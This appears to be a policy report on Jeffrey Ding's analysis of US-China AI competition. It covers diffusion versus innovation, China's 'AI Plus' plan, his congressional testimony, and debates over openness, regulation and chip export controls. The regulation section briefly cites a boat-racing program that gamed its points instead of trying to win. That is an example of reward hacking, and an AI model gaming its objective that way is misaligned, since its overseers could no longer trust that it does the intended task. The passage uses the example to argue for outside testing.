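Ding admits that adoption is hard to measure. He told UBS that he would ignore surveys in which 90% of businesses say they use AI, since respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He would prefer to count each industry's job advertisements for machine-learning engineers, or the tokens (the small units of data that models read and write) that each industry uses. These measures are sensible, but he has not yet published a comparison of the two countries based on them, so his confidence in an American lead still rests mainly on evidence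 from older technologies like the cloud.

### "AI Plus"

China's government now has a policy aimed at the weakness Ding described. It introduced "AI Plus", a programme to put AI into every sector of the economy, in its 2024 work report, according to *Des « fondations numériques » à « l’IA partout »* (2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore. The State Council followed with a detailed plan in August 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Chinese professor Gong Ke said the plan aims for AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, as Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026) reported. He also pointed out that the plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, according to a transcript published by Geopolitechs.

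This makes one of Ding's claims look dated. In March 2025 he said that China put innovation first, according to *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), a podcast page from CSIS, a Washington think tank. He had some reason to think so. In a 2018 speech, which Ding describes at the start of his Foreign Affairs essay *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), Xi Jinping said that disruptive innovation could change history. But "AI Plus" was already a year old when Ding spoke, and five months later it became a national plan.

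Two Harvard researchers, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, take nearly the opposite view and call China's strategy "diffusion-forward". Chen said in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that Beijing sets goals, local governments turn them into instructions, state investors fund companies that apply AI, and big manufacturers agree to try the products. In December 2025, eight ministries issued targets for individual production processes in industries from shipbuilding to textiles. The researchers' main example is UBTECH, a humanoid robot maker. According to Harvard's summary of their paper, Liuzhou's city government invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring its robots into local car factories.

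Chen and Rithmire are probably right about what Beijing wants, but Ding could still be right about what China can do. Chen said that humanoid robots have not spread widely, that their hands are still clumsy and that UBTECH's need much more improvement. State money can also produce the appearance of adoption, as with the state-owned firms that invest in robot makers and then buy from them. And officials could reach 90% penetration by choosing a generous definition, so the figure is open to the same objection as the surveys Ding distrusts.

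*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), a commentary from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, goes further than Chen and Rithmire. It suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI, citing its use in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding complained about this kind of list in 2019. The list shows that China uses AI in many places, but not how many Chinese factories or hospitals use it or how that compares with America.

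Rapid adoption could also cause trouble within China. Scott Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the policy could bring enormous growth and social unrest. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) reported that by August 2026 AI was beginning to reshape China's job market, and that some economists thought state support for AI might weaken the economy. Chen noted that local officials have little reason to worry about migrant workers who lose their jobs, because those workers are usually registered as residents somewhere else. That might speed up adoption for a while, but it also makes Beijing more likely to notice a problem only once it is serious.

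### What the reviewers asked

*Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Asia Policy, contains four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviews were all broadly favourable but raised some hard questions.

Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objected that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy. He also doubted that politicians would plan for benefits that arrive decades later. Ding replied that researchers can make reasonable guesses from patents, by checking how many different fields use a new technology's vocabulary. On the second objection, he said his job was to find out how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and that acting on the answer was up to politicians. That second reply is reasonable for a scholar, but less so for Ding, who has repeatedly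 advised Congress.

David Kang of the University of Southern California thought Japan failed to catch up with the United States mainly because it had far fewer people and avoided economic reform. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He added that China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, whereas Japan's reached 71% in the 1990s. Those figures show that China is further behind than Japan was at its peak, but they don't explain why China would also stop catching up.

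Kang also found a figure in the book that is awkward for its argument. Productivity gains accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, which suggests that China was very good at absorbing technology for three decades. Ding replied that China's productivity is still far below America's. Both are right, but Kang's point is about how fast China was improving, which is arguably a better guide to whether it will catch up.

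Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, raised the most important question for AI when they asked whether it might differ from earlier technologies by replacing workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. People had to rewire factories to use electricity, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records. If AI can do much of the engineering, a shortage of engineers will hold China back less, and having the best model will matter more. Ding did not address this question in his reply.

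Ding has rejected the idea that one breakthrough will decide the contest. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he contrasted a sprint to AGI, which many American officials expect one country to win within a few years, with a "diffusion marathon" that lasts for decades. He told the South China Morning Post that electricity took four decades to raise American productivity because other inventions, such as steam turbines, had to come first. War on the Rocks observed that Chinese policy arguably treats the contest as a marathon too.

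Long delays are normal, as the electricity comparison shows, but AI may not have one. The Chinese online sellers were earning more within about two years of getting their AI tools. This does not refute Ding, because individual firms usually gain well before a whole economy does, but it is a faster start than a four-decade delay would suggest. Chen takes a position between the two sides. He thinks breakthroughs in leading models are perhaps the most important influence on diffusion, but he insists that factories will not adopt them automatically.

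By 2026 Ding was, if anything, more confident. He told UBS that it would be "very surprising" for China to lead in spreading AI, and that the United States had a much larger margin for error. He was also studying how accidents might slow adoption, as they did for nuclear power. He thought one highly publicised AI failure could set a country's adoption back by years, and that careful regulation might therefore increase AI use in the long run.

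## What did Ding advise on talent, openness, regulation and export controls?

Ding has mostly advised Washington to stay calm, to learn more about China before acting, and to spend money on getting technology into use as well as inventing it. He favours an open economy and moderate regulation of AI. In his testimony, he took no firm position on export controls, probably the most disputed part of American policy towards Chinese AI.

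His recommendations changed only a little between the three hearings.

| | June 2019 | February 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General approach | Act deliberately; the status quo is defensible | Don't overhype China's science and technology | Don't overhype China's AI |
| Advice for Congress | Revive the Office of Technology Assessment | The same | The same |
| Spending | Help start-ups reach the market, for example with Defense Department loans | Train a broad workforce and help small businesses adopt AI | The same |
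| Safety | Reduce the risk of accidents and loss of control | None | No separate item, but support for "sensible guardrails" |

Ding's advice to stay calm follows from his belief that the United States was well ahead, since a country with a secure lead has time to wait. In February 2023 he told the commissioners that they received many proposals for action, and that "even the most agreeable policy interventions can backfire".

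In 2019, Ding cited *Falling Behind?* (2014), a history by the demographer Michael Teitelbaum of how increases in science funding can go wrong. Teitelbaum describes a cycle that has recurred since the Second World War. People raise the alarm about a shortage of scientists, the government pays to train more of them, and then the money stops growing and many of the new scientists can't find research jobs. For example, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Laboratories took on many more young researchers, who then had to compete for grants from a budget that had stopped growing.

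This is a good reason to avoid bursts of spending, but it isn't much of an argument for the status quo. Waiting can backfire too, especially if the lead is smaller than Ding thought. The warning also applies to his own proposals, because a rush to train AI technicians could end the same way as a rush to train biologists.

### Better advice for Congress

At all three hearings, Ding asked for the return of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which gave Congress technical advice from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. He thought members were relying on poor evidence, like the spending figure in the House white paper. Commissioner Thea Lee agreed in 2019 that the country had long neglected this kind of expertise.

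Ding gave the senators an example of the analysis he wanted. In 1969, when many Americans thought the Soviet Union was close to taking the lead in technology, a CIA report concluded that America's lead was growing because the country was better at spreading new technology. The example shows that a careful assessment can contradict popular opinion. But an existing agency produced the report, so it doesn't show that Congress needs a new one.

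Congress has largely taken that view. In 2019 House appropriators put $6 million for the office into a spending bill, but the funding did not become law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had set up its own science and technology team that January. Later that year the National Academy of Public Administration, which had reviewed the question at Congress's request, recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of recreating the OTA. The new team met part of the need, but auditors who mostly examine American programmes are not an obvious source of the comparisons with China that Ding had in mind.

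### Start-ups and the "valley of death"

In 2019 Ding wanted the government to focus less on stopping Chinese investment and more on building up American industry. His main concern was the "valley of death", the stage at which promising research fails to become a widely sold product. According to the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing, he suggested a Defense Department loan programme, modelled on the Energy Department's, for risky start-ups with potentially high returns. He also suggested that companies, universities and hospitals share research tools and data, for example to find drugs for brain disorders.

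The Pentagon did something like the first proposal. In December 2022 it created an Office of Strategic Capital, which Congress later allowed to lend to companies working on important technologies. There is no evidence that the Pentagon got the idea from Ding, who had borrowed it from someone else. AI companies have attracted enormous private investment since 2019, so a shortage of capital now looks like a smaller problem for them.

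### Talent

By 2023 Ding's main spending proposal was to train more ordinary AI engineers, whom he calls practitioners. He told both panels that supporting community colleges, which offer cheap two-year courses, might matter at least as much as producing the best experts. He also wanted "technology diffusion institutions", such as applied technology centres and field services that send advisers to small businesses. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked what threatened America's ability to spread technology, Ding said that policy leaned too heavily towards research spending. He suggested vouchers to help small firms adopt AI, and credited the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 with some steps in the right direction.

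Ding told the Commission that China was making the same mistake. Its government reliably meets its targets for research spending but not its targets for education. In 2018 it spent a smaller share of national income on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research than any of them. One reason he gave was that education takes longer to show results. China had begun to respond. Its education ministry approved an AI degree in 2018, and in a survey published in February 2021, 7% of people studying or working in computer vision had taken it. Ding thought it was too early to judge these efforts.

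The case for community colleges fits Ding's theory well, but he gave the senators no evidence that the colleges had raised AI adoption in the places that tried this approach. The proposal also depends on how much of the work of adapting AI models people will still do. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion. If so, a student who starts a two-year course in adapting models may find that they can adapt themselves by the time she finishes.

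Helen Toner argued for immigration reform at the 2019 hearing. People sometimes confuse her advice with Ding's because they sat on the same panel, but CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, a summary by the Georgetown centre where Toner worked, credits her with recommendations on immigration reform and standards, and him with an assessment of China's capabilities. Toner called American immigration policy "a self-inflicted wound". She accepted that the government should turn away a few applicants with ties to worrying institutions, but argued that long delays for everyone else did more harm. She wanted faster processing, a review of the caps on skilled-worker visas, and a clearer path from student to permanent resident.

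Commissioner Kenneth Lewis asked Toner whether Chinese students might take what they learned home and use it against the United States. Toner replied that researchers published most AI work openly, so a student gained little that was not already on the internet. She also pointed out that a Chinese researcher working in America is not working in China. Her first argument has held up less well than her second, because leading American companies now keep many details of their best models secret.

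### Openness

Ding called openness the bedrock of America's advantage in AI. One reason he gave was that releasing open-source software helps companies recruit the best people and influence technical standards.

The commissioners worried that openness also made theft easier, but James Talent, who pressed the point hardest, did not want to close the system and said that badly aimed restrictions could shut down American research. The disagreement was mostly about where to draw the line. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler wanted the government to decide which uses of AI it most needed to stop from spreading. As an example, he asked Toner whether she would bar American investment in companies that help China watch and oppress people in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale. She said this should probably be at the top of the list of responses. Four months later,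 the Commerce Department restricted American sales to SenseTime, iFlytek and other Chinese firms because of their role there. Ding's argument about national advantage doesn't really cover a case like this, where the reason for a restriction is moral.

Ding discussed openness again before the Senate in 2023, when Senator James Lankford asked about American companies that do AI research with Chinese partners. According to the transcript (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), he described two possible policies. Under "Fortress America", the United States tries to keep every secret from China. Under "run faster", it accepts some leaks because contact with researchers abroad helps its own companies advance. Ding thought openness would always favour the United States in the long run.

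Lankford asked what that was based on, and Ding gave the example of satellites. He said Washington had relaxed its export controls after realising that Chinese companies were buying parts from European suppliers instead. Lankford answered that satellites were a mature technology, while partners in AI research would receive discoveries almost as soon as Americans made them. Senator Michael Bennet blamed a "complete lack of export controls" for China's rise as a rival in space.

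Neither of them had the history quite right. The 2013 law that relaxed the satellite controls kept the ban on exports to China, so the example doesn't show that Washington gave up restricting China, and Bennet had little basis for blaming China's progress over the next decade on a lack of controls. Lankford's objection was the best of the three, because evidence from one industry didn't justify Ding's use of "always."

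When Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senators that the basic technology of AI should be open, as the internet's is, Ding agreed about basic infrastructure but was less convinced about powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT, which outsiders could use only through the company's own servers and under its rules. He pointed out that Chinese developers could not use it at all. This was a sensible compromise, but it gives less protection than he implied, because a rival that gets around the rules can still train its own model on ChatGPT's answers, a technique called distillation.

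### Regulation

In their 2023 article, Ding, Toner and Jenny Xiao responded to a common objection to AI laws, that they would let China take the lead. Ding told the Senate that such claims "do not hold water". If China was years behind, as he and his co-authors thought, a few American rules would not change who was ahead. If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, rules that slow American developers might also slow Chinese ones. In December 2024, Ding still described China as "very much a fast follower" in EIG's podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*.

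Senator Marco Rubio argued the opposing case at the Senate hearing. He accepted that limits on AI might be morally right, but asked whether the country could risk them if an enemy without limits could make faster and more accurate decisions in war. This objection is harder to answer than the commercial one, because being slightly slower than an opponent can lose a battle. But Rubio was talking about military AI, and his worry is little reason to leave ordinary products such as medical software or chatbots unregulated.

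Senator John Cornyn asked Ding why Congress should regulate AI at all instead of the industries that use it. Ding said regulating by sector was a good place to start. He said a system that helps run a nuclear power plant is riskier than most others, and he cited the European Union's list of high-risk uses as a model. He found language models harder to classify. He also didn't think developers should be the only ones checking their systems, since accidents happen even when everyone means well. His example was a boat-racing program that learned to collect points without trying to win the race. He suggested that companies let outside researchers study early versions of a model during training, an idea he credited to Toby Shevlane, a former colleague at GovAI.

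Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the goal was to spread AI as fast as possible or at the best rate. Ding said the two could differ, and that sensible regulation might slow adoption at first but increase it later. Ossoff replied that the discussion was already tilted a little too far towards risk.

The strength of Ding's argument depends on how large the American lead is and how strict the rules are. If China is years behind, the United States could pass even a clumsy law and stay ahead. If China is about seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, a law that delayed every new American model by a year could erase the lead, but a few weeks of required safety tests would not. Ding was therefore right about the moderate rules he had in mind, but his claim does not hold for every kind of "regulatory action".

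Politicians have continued to cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. That December the president signed an order against state AI laws, on the grounds that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Congress was less persuaded, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Others cite the race to argue for more government control, at least over exports. In December 2026 Congress was considering stricter limits on chip sales in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

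### Export controls

Ding did not recommend tightening or loosening export controls in any of his written testimonies. Surprisingly, his February 2023 testimony did not mention the sweeping limits the United States had imposed on advanced chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022.

He did report two relevant facts. The first, which he told the Commission in 2019, was that Chinese planners had learned from the ZTE case that they should depend less on American technology. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, after the company broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and recovered only when the Trump administration lifted the ban that July.

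The second was how dependent China still was in 2023, when far more of its language models used Nvidia's chips than Chinese ones. One exception was PanGu-α, which Huawei trained on its own chips and released in 2021. Huawei apparently trained it with far less computing power than good practice would suggest.

These facts suggest that controls can hurt Chinese companies badly and give them a strong reason to escape them. Ding did not say which effect was larger. When Cornyn asked him how well export controls and rules on outbound investment were slowing China down, he answered only about investment. He supported making companies disclose what they invest in China, but he doubted that every such investment harmed the United States, because some of the profits of firms like Alibaba and ByteDance go back to American investors.

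Ding did not settle the matter in his later commentary either. His rebuttal of Dario Amodei's essay on chip controls focused on when human-level AI will arrive, so it undermines only one of the arguments for the controls. His theory can support either side. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he wrote that without diffusion "even the most extraordinary advances will not matter", which could imply that denying China the chips for a breakthrough is a waste of effort. But businesses also need chips to use AI every day, so a shortage would slow the spread of AI in China as well.

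Toner, Ding's co-author, supported chip controls in May 2025. The case for them is that advanced AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and China cannot yet make enough of its own. Critics think the controls are short-sighted. Daniel Castro argued that they had caused China some friction but had also sped up its drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened competing suppliers, according to ITIF's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026).

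Cold War history gives the critics some support. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an academic study of CoCom's lessons, notes that the allies distrusted one another and broke the rules even though conditions for cooperation were very good. In the worst known case, Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it make quieter submarines. The study also describes how Huawei "adapted and roared back, arguably stronger" after American controls meant to cripple it.

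Huawei's recovery shows that a large company can survive export controls, but Chinese executives still say that China doesn't have enough chips for AI. China has been trying to build its own chip industry since the 1990s, so the controls can't be the only cause of its progress. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far while making Chinese chips better than they would otherwise have been, and the second effect could eventually outweigh the first.

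Ding also pointed out a large gap in the controls to the Senate. In 2023 it was "perfectly legal" for Chinese groups to rent the best American chips over the internet from companies like Amazon and Microsoft. Washington moved to close much of that gap only in November 2026. A new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

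Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate, but if the estimate is roughly right, rented chips have been helping Chinese developers keep up.

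### Did anyone take the advice?

Ding argued that the commissioners were overlooking diffusion, noting that their 2022 report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. He told the senators that a 2022 report by their committee had a long section on China's technological rise but did not mention diffusion or adoption.

The Commission's annual reports suggest that Ding had more influence on how it described China than on what it wanted to do. According to TechNode, the commissioners wrote in 2019 that China was prioritising AI because it underpins many other technologies. This is close to Ding's idea of a general-purpose technology, but the commissioners took it as a reason for alarm and warned of "rapid changes in military capabilities". The 2023 report put its chapter on Chinese education under the heading of potential risks to China's economic competitiveness. That is much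 closer to Ding's view, but Scott Rozelle's figures on high-school attendance would have led the commissioners to the same conclusion without Ding.
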